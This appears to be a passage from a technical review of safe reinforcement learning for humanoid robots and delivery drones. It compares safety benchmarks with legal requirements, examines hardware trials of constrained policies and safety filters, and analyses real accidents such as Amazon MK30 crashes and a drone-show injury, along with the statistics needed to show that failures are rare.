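Tayal and Nambi used an AI model's judgement differently, as the training signal for safety. A vision-language model answered questions about each camera image, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. This saves engineers from writing a cost function for every danger. But the questions for their general navigation tasks refer only to obstacles, so they don't distinguish a person from a chair. Smaller models also gave unreliable scores in rare situations, which cause many of the worst accidents.

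In two of the four environments tested, a simple collision signal led to much lower safety costs than these AI ratings (2.8 instead of 6.9 and 1.2 instead of 3.5), although the robots also succeeded less often. Engineers therefore can't assume that a more detailed safety signal produces a safer policy.

### What the benchmark costs stand for

| Benchmark | Closest real requirement | Safety results | Breaches during training | People | Contact force |
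|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Keep out of certain areas and don't touch certain objects | Averages | Counted | Moving objects only | Not limited |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | The same, plus a speed limit in one task | Averages | Ignored | None | Not limited |
| GUARD | Keep away from fixed and moving hazards | Averages | Counted | Moving hazards only | Sensed by some robots, but not limited |
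| Safety-CHORES, as Tayal and Nambi used it | Avoid damage to the home | Averages, and the share of successes without a breach | Not reported | Not among the hazard categories | Not reported |

The changes in colour and lighting are the closest any of these tests comes to a sensor fault. None of the published results includes a blocked camera, a frozen sensor reading or a failed motor. The costs also don't measure the energy of an impact, the force on a person's body or whether a robot falls on someone, which are the main concerns in laws, standards and hazard analyses.

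Researchers built these benchmarks to compare algorithms, and a simple cost is good enough for that. Ray and colleagues describe their environments as inspired by practical safety problems, not as exact simulations of them. It would be a mistake to cite a low cost on such a benchmark as evidence that a product is safe.

### A benchmark built from the requirements

A benchmark for products would start from what the machine must not do. These are some of the measurements it would need:

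| Requirement | What the simulator has to include | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A Category 2 drone causes less injury than a 15-joule impact | People below the drone, and motor failures | Energy of the worst impact, including falls |
| A C2 drone stays 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 in low-speed mode | Bystanders who move, and gusts | Share of flights with any breach, and the closest approach |
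| A drone loses control at most once in 10,000 hours | The full range of permitted weather | Losses of control per hour, with a 95% upper limit |
| A robot does not press or hit a person too hard | Adults and children, with different limits for each part of the body | Highest force in each contact |
| A robot can stop without falling on anyone | Stop commands at random moments, with people nearby | Share of stops that fail |
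| A robot brakes for a toddler when carrying hot tea | Camera images, and toddlers who hide or run | Share of encounters in which it brakes too late |

The benchmark would have to repeat each test with faulty sensors and report each requirement separately. Safety Gym's experiments combined all unsafe events into one cost, so fewer broken vases could offset more collisions with moving objects. The results should include the number of episodes, because 200 episodes without a breach would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1.5%, by the rule of three.

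If the machine has a safety filter, the benchmark should report how often the filter steps in. The benchmark should count breaches that occur during training only if the machine will keep learning in people's homes.

Such a benchmark would be expensive to build, and some of its results, such as contact forces, would be hard to trust. Zhao and colleagues criticise Safety Gym for simplifying contact so much that objects do not bounce off each other realistically. A simulated peak force means little until engineers have compared the simulator's contact model with real impacts on a test dummy.

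### Why simulation is still necessary

Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Even a Safety Gym run that kept exactly to its limit throughout training would contain 250,000 unsafe steps for Point or Car, and 2.5 million for Doggo. GUARD's drone with the safety layer had one of the lowest cost rates in the benchmark, 0.0004 per step, but that still amounts to about 2,400 unsafe steps over 6 million training steps. Nobody could allow a real robot to take that many unsafe steps near people. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) adds that collecting rewards from real robots is expensive.

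Simulation also lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation exactly. They can send the same simulated toddler towards the same robot a thousand times, with the filter on or off, or with one camera blocked, and see how each change affects the outcome. Physical tests with a dummy would vary slightly from run to run.

Some researchers now replace the hand-built simulator with a learned one. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes training a VLA inside a model that predicts future video frames and the risk of a collision. This could make it easier to simulate cluttered homes. But the policy then trains on predicted risks, and it might learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as the acrobatic drones learned to exploit their low-level controller.

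Simulation is also useful for testing how often rare failures occur. Supporting a claim that a drone loses control less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, or about 11 billion steps at 100 steps a second. That is 14 times as many steps as Gräfe and colleagues used to train their Crazyflie policy. A company with enough computers could run this test for every software update, which would hardly be practical with real drones.

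Failures in simulation are stronger evidence than successes. If a drone flies too close to a tree in a simulator with still air and perfect sensors, its maker has little reason to expect the real drone to do better and should fix the policy before flying it. If the drone passes every simulated test, the maker still has to find out how the real drone differs from the simulated one.

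## Experiments on real drones and robots

Running a policy on a real machine can show how that machine differs from the simulated one. Four recent papers describe such tests on the Unitree G1 humanoid or on small Crazyflie drones. In all four, the policies were trained in simulation, with constraints or safety filters, and then run on the real machine without further training. Most of the numbers in these papers come from simulation, and only one paper gives the number of runs on the real machine.

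### Posture limits on a humanoid

Mestres and colleagues used RSGF-RL, which adjusts each training update to keep the expected cost within its limit, to train the G1 to walk, squat and crawl. When the robot walked, it had to stay within the limits on height, lean and balance described earlier. When it squatted, its base (roughly its hips) had to stay at least 0.4 metres above the ground. When it crawled, its base and head had to stay below 0.2 metres, as if passing under a low shelf.

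The simulation experiments used five random seeds to train each policy and measured the violation rate over 10-second episodes. The constrained walking policy had far fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. The constrained squatting and crawling policies kept to their height limits. Plain PPO did not, which is unsurprising because it was rewarded for copying recorded human movements, not for keeping to a height limit.

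A harder comparison, for squatting only, included other ways of making a policy safe:

| Method compared with RSGF-RL | Safety | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Worse | Worse |
| PPO with Lagrangian | Worse | Very similar |
| PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty | Similar | Similar |

For a single task like this one, a team that can try several penalties may gain little from the constrained method. But each attempt requires a lot of training. One squatting policy took about 590 million steps, or 3,300 hours of simulated movement, and the team would have to repeat the search for every new task.

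Mestres and colleagues say that RSGF-RL's own settings needed little tuning for their drone. But $\alpha$, which controls how quickly an update may use up the remaining safety margin, was 5,000 times larger for the drone than for the humanoid, so an engineer with a new robot might still have to search for a good value.

The evidence from the real G1 consists of pictures and video. The paper's experimental section and training appendices don't report the number of runs, how long they lasted or how many violations occurred. The robot can evidently perform these movements with the trained policies, but all the violation rates come from simulation.

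### A drone that dodges moving obstacles

Mestres and colleagues also trained a Crazyflie to hover at a target that moved every five seconds. The arena contained a varying number of obstacles, some moving at random and others heading for the drone. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from every obstacle and the edge of the arena.

The comparison with plain PPO was fairer here than in the squatting and crawling tasks because PPO's reward included penalties for entering the 0.1-metre margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for crashing. In simulation, plain PPO still gave up safety for a higher reward, and larger penalties made training unstable. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and performed the task about as well. The researchers acknowledge that more careful tuning might have made plain PPO safer, and they did not test CPO or the Lagrangian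 method on the drone.

The safety target was lenient. The cost was designed to allow a breach in at most 5% of episodes, so even a drone that met this target exactly could enter the margin in 18 episodes an hour.

On the real Crazyflie, the policy avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, and one picture shows the drone dodging two approaching obstacles. This test is more relevant to homes than the humanoid's posture limits, because people also move towards drones. But the paper again doesn't report the number of flights, so nobody can compare the real violation rate with the simulated one.

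### Training with a safety filter and keeping it

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a real Crazyflie 2.0 drone to compare policies trained with a safety filter to policies given one only after training. The filter uses a model of the drone to plan 10 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and check that the drone can continue safely.

The drone flew a figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. It had to stay within 0.95 metres of the centre in both horizontal directions, fly no faster than 2 metres per second in either direction and tilt no more than about 14 degrees. The figure of eight extended past the position limit, so a drone that followed it perfectly would have broken the rule. The researchers flew each of five policies five times, always from the same starting point and with the filter switched on:

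| How the policy trained | Tracking score (at most 375) | Jerkiness of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter or a penalty | 264 | 237 |
| Without the filter, with a penalty for breaches | 312 | 144 |
| With the filter and a small penalty for corrections | 314 | 235 |
| With the filter and a medium penalty for corrections | 316 | 200 |
| With the filter and a large penalty for corrections | 306 | 154 |

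Training with the filter raised the score by up to 20% compared with training without any safety measure. This supports the concern that a policy may perform badly with a filter it wasn't trained with. However, an ordinary penalty for breaches improved the score nearly as much. The best filter-trained policy scored only 1.5% higher than the policy trained with that penalty, and its commands were 39% jerkier. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report the 1.5% gain alongside a 7% increase in jerkiness, but those figures come from different policies, and the one that was only 7% jerkier scored 2% lower.

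The filter made a larger difference during training. In the simulator used to prepare for these flights, the policy without any safety measure broke a limit in 48% of training steps, compared with 14% for the policy penalized for breaches and 3% for the best policy trained with the filter.

These flights are weak evidence of how well the filter enforced its limits, because the paper does not report how often the drone breached them in the air. The filter's guarantee also did not strictly apply. It requires an upper bound on the model's prediction error, and the researchers set this bound at 0.052 although they had measured an error of 0.127. They treated the larger errors as outliers. They also let the filter exceed the limits, with a penalty, so that it could always find a solution. These choices were practical and let the drone fly, but a manufacturer could not cite the filter's proof as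 safety evidence for a drone that uses them.

An external motion-capture system tracked the drone. A home drone would have to estimate its position with its own sensors, which would add errors that this experiment did not include.

### Training with a safety filter and removing it

A humanoid may have too little computing power to run a safety filter, and noisy estimates of its own position can cause errors in the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore used a filter based on control barrier functions only during training. The filter corrected unsafe actions in the simulator, and the reward penalised the policy for requesting them. The researchers then ran the policy without the filter.

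They first tested this approach on a simple simulated robot that had to reach a goal on a flat surface without hitting obstacles or walls. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Filter on during use | Filter off during use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

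The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it so much that, when the filter was removed, the policy did worse than one with no safety training. Adding the safety reward prevented most of this. The reward alone did almost as well as the reward and filter together, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could easily be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when the robot's movements were noisy, at 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the reward alone.

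Removing the filter still increased failures, from 1.0% to 7.3% even for the policy with both kinds of safety training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw the same problem in simulated drones. A policy trained with a small penalty for corrections scored 213 out of 250 with its filter and 11 without it. A policy trained with a very large penalty kept its score without the filter, but every policy they tested broke its limits. They concluded that engineers should leave the filter in place.

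Their advice is safer for machines near people. Yang and colleagues are right that noisy estimates can cause a filter to make errors, but the policy has to act on the same noisy data. Training may make the policy more tolerant of that noise, though neither paper reports a direct comparison on a real robot, with the filter on and off, that would show how much.

The filter-trained policy guided a real G1 through an obstacle course without a filter. A depth camera located the obstacles, which the software treated as upright cylinders. When the researchers commanded the robot to walk into an obstacle, it changed its velocity and avoided the collision. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets with 14-centimetre risers. It could not see the stairs, so it relied on its joint sensors.

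The safety rule for stairs was that the moving foot must not hit the riser of the next step. In an indoor test on steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its foot on a riser and stumbled when using an ordinary policy, but climbed up and down with the filter-trained policy. The robot also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. The paper does not report the number of attempts for any of these tests.

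The filter alone may not explain the result on the high steps. The researchers also made the reward for lifting the feet depend on the height of the step ahead, and they added a penalty on the force of the moving foot. They do not make clear whether the ordinary policy was trained with these changes too. If it was not, the changes may explain much of the difference.

### Six drones among obstacles

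In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew up to six Crazyflie 2.1 drones together, each 9.2 centimetres across. The drones did all their sensing and computing on board and shared their positions and velocities by radio. Yang's team had also used control barrier functions to correct actions during training, but Chiu's team used them only to shape the reward. The rewards discouraged the drones from coming too close to obstacles and to one another, but no filter corrected their actions in flight.

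The simulated tests were harder than the real ones, with eight drones and 50 random layouts. When the drones flew straight through a field of obstacles, all eight arrived without a collision in 88% of trials. When they had to swap sides, so that their paths crossed, this fell to 48%. The swapping task also shows how much the safety terms in the reward mattered:

| Safety terms in the reward | All eight arrive without a collision | Drones that hit another drone | Drones that hit an obstacle |
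|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 26% | 21% |
| Throughout training | 31% | 1% | 4% |
| Only in the later stages | 48% | 10% | 8% |

The researchers chose the policy in the last row, which completed the task most often. The policy trained with the safety terms throughout had far fewer collisions but failed to reach its goal more often. For a drone that flies near people, that policy is probably the better choice, even with more unfinished flights.

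The real drones flew along 10-metre lines through six arrangements of obstacles, in a warehouse and outdoors. Chiu and colleagues report "near zero collision rates" but give no counts. In separate tests, a single drone flew through gaps as narrow as 20 centimetres, which left about 5 centimetres on each side. Groups of four swapped places through gaps in a row of obstacles, and three drones on crossing paths gave way to each other without a central controller.

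The drones' sensors suit these courses better than a home. Each drone has four distance sensors that each cover 45 degrees, so together they cover only half of the directions around it. The policy learned to fly only where the sensors could see, but a person could still approach from a blind spot. The software also keeps only the middle row of each sensor's image, because every obstacle in training reached from floor to ceiling. The drone could therefore miss a tabletop just below it or a hanging lamp just above it. The researchers warn that the policy may not be able to handle fast obstacles, strong wind or unpredictable people.

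### The trials compared

| Study | Machine | Limit | Runs on hardware | Breaches on hardware | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mestres and colleagues | Unitree G1 | Height, lean and balance | Number not given | No count | None described |
| Mestres and colleagues | Crazyflie | 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | Number not given | No count | Approaching obstacles |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Crazyflie 2.0 | Position, speed and tilt | 25 flights of 15 seconds | No count | None added |
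| Yang and colleagues | Unitree G1 | Clear of obstacles and stair risers | Number not given | No count | Commands to walk into obstacles; rough outdoor steps |
| Chiu and colleagues | Up to six Crazyflie 2.1 drones | Clear of obstacles and other drones | Six layouts, repeats not given | "Near zero" collisions | Crossing paths; outdoor flight |

Total flight time can be calculated only for Pizarro Bejarano's team, which flew for six and a quarter minutes. Much longer trials are possible, since the air-hockey arm that Liu and colleagues trained with ATACOM completed 3,000 episodes on a real table in about a day. Their TIAGo robot avoided a person while holding a cup upright, which is closer to housework than any test listed in this table.

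### Tested limits and required limits

The limits in these experiments correspond only partly to those in laws and standards:

| Requirement | Closest limit in the four studies | What the test lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A C2 drone stays 30 m from bystanders, or 5 m in low-speed mode | A Crazyflie stays 0.1 m from obstacles | Bystanders, and at least 50 times the distance |
| A C2 drone in low-speed mode flies no faster than 3 m/s | A Crazyflie flies no faster than 2 m/s in each horizontal direction | A count of breaches |
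| A machine stays within its defined movement space (EU Machinery Regulation) | A Crazyflie stays inside an arena | Gusts, and a count of breaches |
| A Category 2 drone causes less injury than a 15-joule impact | None | A heavier drone, and motor failures |
| A drone loses control at most once in 10,000 hours (the SORA example) | None | Thousands of flight hours |
| A home robot does not become unstable (ISO 13482) | A G1 keeps its height, lean and balance within limits | Pushes, and people nearby |
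| A home robot does not run into people (ISO 13482) | A G1 keeps clear of cylinders | People who move |
| A robot presses on a trapped chest or hand with at most 140 newtons (ISO 10218) | None | Any measurement of contact force |
| An emergency stop does not create a new danger (EU Machinery Regulation) | None | A stop command |

The limits on speed and position match the requirements most closely. A drone that kept to 2 metres per second along each horizontal axis could reach at most 2.8 metres per second horizontally, just under the European low-speed limit. We can learn much less about injuries from the experiments. A 47-gram Crazyflie moving at 2 metres per second has less than a tenth of a joule of kinetic energy, so researchers can safely let it crash indoors, but they could not test a heavier delivery drone as freely.

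The humanoid's posture limits need particular care because they protect people only indirectly. A robot that stays upright will not fall on anyone, which removes one of the hazards in the tea example. But it can still walk into a toddler at a harmful speed, and a crawling robot could keep its head below 20 centimetres while kneeling on someone's hand.

The limits can discourage behavior that would be safer for a person. If a child grabs the robot's leg, the gentlest response might be to crouch, but a low posture violates the walking policy's limits. A fall also has the same cost whether the robot lands in an empty room or on a child. To limit harm to bystanders, engineers would need costs that depend on where people are and how hard the robot touches them.

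### What a few successful runs can establish

A video of a single success is enough to show that a policy trained with RSGF-RL can work on a real humanoid, or that a microcontroller with 192 kilobytes of memory can steer a drone between obstacles. Before these trials, it was reasonable to doubt both.

A video of a robot succeeding once doesn't show that it succeeds reliably, so viewers need to know how many attempts there were. A robot that climbs a staircase safely only half the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts, and its team could honestly publish a video of that success.

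Even when the number of runs is known, a handful of runs can rule out only very high failure rates. Five flights without a breach are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. Pizarro Bejarano's 25 flights total 375 seconds, so even if none had contained a breach, they would have supported an upper limit of only about 29 breaches per hour. That calculation also treats five different policies as one.

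A few runs can't show whether the real machine matches the simulated one either. In the simulated straight-line task, 2.5% of Chiu's drones collided or didn't arrive. If six real drones flew each of the six layouts once and failed at the same rate, there would be a 40% chance of no failures. A result with no failures therefore wouldn't rule out that the real drones were somewhat less safe than the simulated ones.

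Small trials detect large differences between policies more reliably than small differences. Suppose an ordinary policy fails all three of its attempts at a high staircase, and a filter-trained policy succeeds on all three. If the two were equally good, the chance that all three failures would be the ordinary policy's is 1 in 20. With four attempts each and the same split, the chance would be 1 in 70. But telling a 1% failure rate reliably from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 runs of each policy.

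Researchers can learn more from each run by recording how close the machine came to its limit. Five flights in which a drone stayed at least 30 centimetres from every obstacle are more reassuring than five in which it passed 11 centimetres away, although all ten satisfy a 10-centimetre rule. Yang and colleagues plot the safety margin over time for their obstacle course, which is more useful than just stating that the robot avoided the obstacles.

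Engineers still have to be careful when using such measurements to predict rare events. On the real Crazyflie, the average prediction error plus three standard deviations was 0.052. If the errors had followed a normal distribution, only about one in 740 would have exceeded this value. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead found "a significant number of outliers", the largest nearly two and a half times this value. A margin based on the drone's typical behaviour would have been too small when the drone was most likely to hit something.

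## Accidents and operating experience

Robots and drones in regular use encounter conditions that nobody planned for in the laboratory. The best-documented accidents involve Amazon's MK30, a six-propeller delivery drone that takes off, flies and lands autonomously. It may weigh up to 37 kilograms, more than 800 times as much as the 44-gram Crazyflie Brushless.

None of the accident records or news reports discussed here shows whether a learned policy flies the MK30, so we can't use them to estimate how often learned controllers fail. But we can still ask of each crash whether a constraint on the controller would have prevented it.

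### Two drones that switched off in mid-air

Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed while coming in to land at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. The first cut power to its propellers at 66 metres and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, the second did the same from 56 metres. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the crashes to false readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures height with laser pulses, which caused the software to register a landing.

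RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces one crash record in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US civil aviation accidents, blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The trigger is therefore uncertain, but both accounts attribute the crashes to the altitude readings.

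A constraint on the policy would not have helped. Even with a strict rule never to stop its motors more than a metre above the ground, the drone would have stopped them, because the height it received from the lidar was close to zero. A safety filter that used the same lidar would also have allowed the shutdown.

A second, independent measurement might have prevented both crashes. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so the lidar alone could not have switched off the motors. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. Its spokesperson called it irresponsible to assume they would have prevented an accident, and said the company had found other ways to replicate their function. Amazon later changed the system to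 use several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident.

Software can catch some of these errors without extra hardware. An object takes about 3.7 seconds to fall 66 metres, so a drone that was at that height a moment ago cannot already be on the ground. This check works only if the false reading appears suddenly, and the published accounts don't describe how the reading changed.

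### A drone caught between two obstacles

In February 2025, Amazon's staff at Pendleton deliberately created a difficult situation for an MK30 drone by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault.

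Two constraints on the controller could plausibly have helped here. A minimum distance from every obstacle would have ruled out descending onto the cart, but only if the drone had detected the cart, which the NTSB does not establish. A second constraint could have kept the drone on the ground after an unexpected impact until a person had checked it, and would have required the drone only to detect the impact.

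An engineer who trains a policy by reinforcement learning could easily miss the second rule. If every simulated episode ends at the first collision, the policy never learns what to do after one.

### Two drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's account of the first collision, as reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), gives most of this timeline:

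| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 2 km from Amazon's base |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | The crane's crew raises it |
| 9:47 | The first drone takes off |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| About 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |
| About midday | Amazon's next routine scan is due |

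*October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025) gives the time of the second collision. Neither crash hurt anyone, though at least one battery caught fire. The NTSB's factual reports do not give a probable cause.

The planned route was about 61 metres above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the top of the crane was at about 60 metres. Planning failed because Amazon's procedure relied on two scans a day, which could not detect a crane that went up half an hour after the first scan. The remaining protection was the drones' own sensors, which did not prevent either collision.

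A minimum-distance constraint would have depended on those sensors detecting the crane early. The MK30 flies at about 30 metres per second. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds, as in the earlier wall example, it needs 93 metres to stop. It could turn or climb instead, but its sensors would still have to detect a thin lattice boom from some distance away.

The second collision would have been much easier to prevent. The first drone reached the crane about two minutes after take-off, so if the second flew a similar route, it took off about seven minutes after the first had crashed. Amazon could have avoided the second crash with a rule that grounds every drone on a route when one of them stops transmitting unexpectedly. Such a rule belongs in the dispatch system, because a policy flying one aircraft has no information about what has happened to another.

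Amazon's delivery drones crashed into the same obstacle twice within minutes. Amazon concluded from an internal review that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault, and it added more inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that the repeated crash pointed to a systemic problem. The association's explanation fits the timeline better, because the delivery service also includes the inspections and the dispatch system.

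### Cables above the delivery point

The MK30 drone delivers without landing: it descends to about 4 metres, drops the package and climbs away. In November 2025, one clipped an internet cable while climbing from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas, and then made an emergency landing. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing from a garden in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage. Nobody was hurt in either accident.

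The Amazon delivery drone that crashed in Michigan became entangled in power lines, according to the FAA's preliminary report, cited in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

A constraint on distance from obstacles would again depend on detecting a thin cable. But if a drone has just come down safely, the path it took was clear, so the controller could require it to climb within a narrow column around that path. This constraint needs only an accurate position, though the column must be wide enough to allow for gusts. The accounts don't describe the drones' exact paths, so it is uncertain whether this constraint would have prevented either accident.

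In February 2026, an MK30 drone on a delivery flight hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* reports minimal damage to the building and no injuries but gives no cause, which makes the crash harder to learn from.

### A boundary in the wrong place

The worst injury occurred at a holiday light show in Orlando in 2024, when a light-show drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who then needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* summarises the NTSB's final report, published in September 2026. The show began with its flight area 18 metres out of position, which moved the drones closer to the audience. The pilot had also not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary meant to contain the drones. He continued the show after losing control of 43 drones.

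In the Orlando drone show accident, the geofence coordinates were wrong. A drone also broke through the geofence and was still moving at about 20 metres per second when it hit a boy. A safety filter could enforce a geofence, but neither the filter nor a better-trained policy would have corrected the coordinates. Sky Elements, the company that ran the show, now requires two certified pilots, independent checks of the settings, larger safety zones and signed checklists.

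### Humanoids that kicked people

Press coverage of humanoid accidents relies heavily on videos from public shows, where robots make faster and larger movements than they would need in a home. In June 2026, NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reported that a Unitree G1 had kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. He was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff were slow to react.

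Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the boy leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick. According to Lim, organisers of such shows program the moves into the robots. Neither account establishes whether an operator was controlling this robot at the time or describes the software that kept it balanced, which could have been a learned policy.

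The robot seems to have done what somebody programmed or commanded it to do. The posture limits that Mestres and colleagues used for their G1 would not have protected the boy, because a robot can stay upright while kicking someone. The robot needed a rule against kicking when anyone is within reach, and sensors to detect people all around it. The organisers could have protected the boy more simply with a barrier. An emergency stop might have made things worse, since a robot balancing on one leg could have fallen on him.

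Lim gives the force of a G1's kick as about 100 newtons, below the 140 newtons that ISO's factory-robot standard allows on an adult's trapped chest. Lim's figure is probably too low for an impact, though. In the ISO/TS 15066 chest model, a leg with an effective mass of 3 kilograms would reach 100 newtons at about 0.4 metres per second. The abdomen is softer than the chest, so the same speed would produce less force there, but a spinning kick is much faster than 0.4 metres per second.

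NDTV also describes a robot that tripped during a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026 and then threw kicks near the performers. A simple constraint on the controller could have helped. A robot can sense when its body has tilted too far or hit the ground, and it could then stop its routine and hold still without needing to recognise people.

In another demonstration, a humanoid kicked towards the engineer operating it and knocked the remote control out of his hands, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. Nobody has announced the cause, but the engineer was standing within the robot's reach while holding its remote control. A second operator standing further away with a separate stop button would have been a sensible precaution.

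### Loon's balloons

In at least one well-known case, reinforcement learning has controlled aircraft in a commercial fleet. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they could stay within range of the people they served only by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions.

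Bellemare, Candido and colleagues described a learned controller for Loon's balloons in *Nature* in 2020. They trained it in simulation, using past wind data with random variations so that it would cope with inaccurate forecasts. Every few minutes, the controller made the balloon rise, sink or stay at its current height. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, balloons with the learned controller stayed within 50 kilometres of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's previous algorithm.

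The balloons' safety did not depend only on the policy. Google researchers later released a simulator of the same problem, the Balloon Learning Environment, which includes three safety layers that can override the policy's commands, like the safety filters described earlier. One keeps the balloon above a minimum altitude, another protects its envelope from dangerous pressure, and the third saves battery power.

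Loon's experiment compared the new controller with the old one in the same period and region, which makes it much stronger evidence than a video of one successful flight. But it measured how well the balloons held their position. A balloon steered into the wrong wind usually just drifted out of range, whereas a humanoid that misplaces a foot can fall on someone within a second. Loon produced no further operating data after Alphabet closed it in 2021.

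### Who has to report an accident

In the United States, operators must notify the NTSB immediately if a drone kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness certificate or approval suffers substantial damage. Pilots who fly under Part 107 must also report to the FAA within ten days any serious injury, and any damage of more than $500 to property other than the drone.

Many smaller accidents fall below these thresholds. The NTSB called the Waco cable strike a "non-action event" and did not investigate it, although Amazon had reported it and the FAA opened its own inquiry. An official record may also rely on the operator's account. CHIRP, a British aviation-safety organisation, reproduces a record of a commercial drone that crashed in woodland near Coventry Hospital in March 2025. The information came from a form the pilot submitted.

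Home robots have no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transportation accidents in the US. US law requires companies that make or sell consumer products to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to report accidents in which their product caused death or serious harm to health. Both duties depend on the company finding out about the problem, and a parent whose robot nearly fell on a child may never tell the manufacturer.

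Near misses are useful to study because they are more common than injuries and often have the same causes. A humanoid could record every stumble, hard contact and intervention by its safety filter. The Machinery Regulation will require some machines to store data on safety-related decisions, but this data will not necessarily be public.

Accident records also contain little about software. In its report on the February 2025 crash, the NTSB included the pilot's age, medical class and flying hours but not the drone's software version. It also listed "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings, although the drone itself detected the other aircraft and descended.

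Incident databases built from news articles can obscure whether machine learning caused an accident. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry labeled "AI generated", attributes the December 2024 crashes to "an AI malfunction". The NTSB blamed an altitude error from a software update, which could have happened in a drone with no machine learning. Investigators could resolve this ambiguity by recording in every case which functions used a learned model, which software version was running, and whether a safety filter intervened.

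### How many hours it takes to show that failures are rare

Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure per million hours at 95% confidence requires about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. Ten thousand robots that each work 4 hours a day would reach this total in 75 days, which is feasible for a successful manufacturer but not for a research laboratory.

A few failures do not make the claim impossible, but they increase the hours required. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing at most $k$ of them in $t$ hours is

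$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{(\lambda t)^i}{i!}\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible. For a target of one failure per million hours, the requirements are:

| Failures observed | Hours needed | Days for 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 75 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 119 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 157 |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 194 |

Estimates of the failure rate of Amazon's drones depend heavily on complete crash records. The company says its drones have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and make nearly 6,000 flights a day. Assuming 300,000 flights of 15 minutes each, the fleet flew 75,000 hours that year. If the crashes in Richardson and Huntington Woods were the only losses of control, the true rate could be as high as one in 11,900 hours, which would just meet the limit of one in 10,000 hours from the earlier SORA example.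 A third crash that nobody filmed would raise this upper bound to one in 9,700 hours, which exceeds the limit. At the current pace of about 1,500 flight hours a day, the drones would need more than five years without a failure to support a claim of one per million hours.

Underreporting has the same effect in homes. If owners report only one failure in five, a fleet with no reported failures needs 15 million hours rather than 3 million. Robots that detect and record their own falls would reduce this problem, as long as the manufacturer counts every recorded fall.

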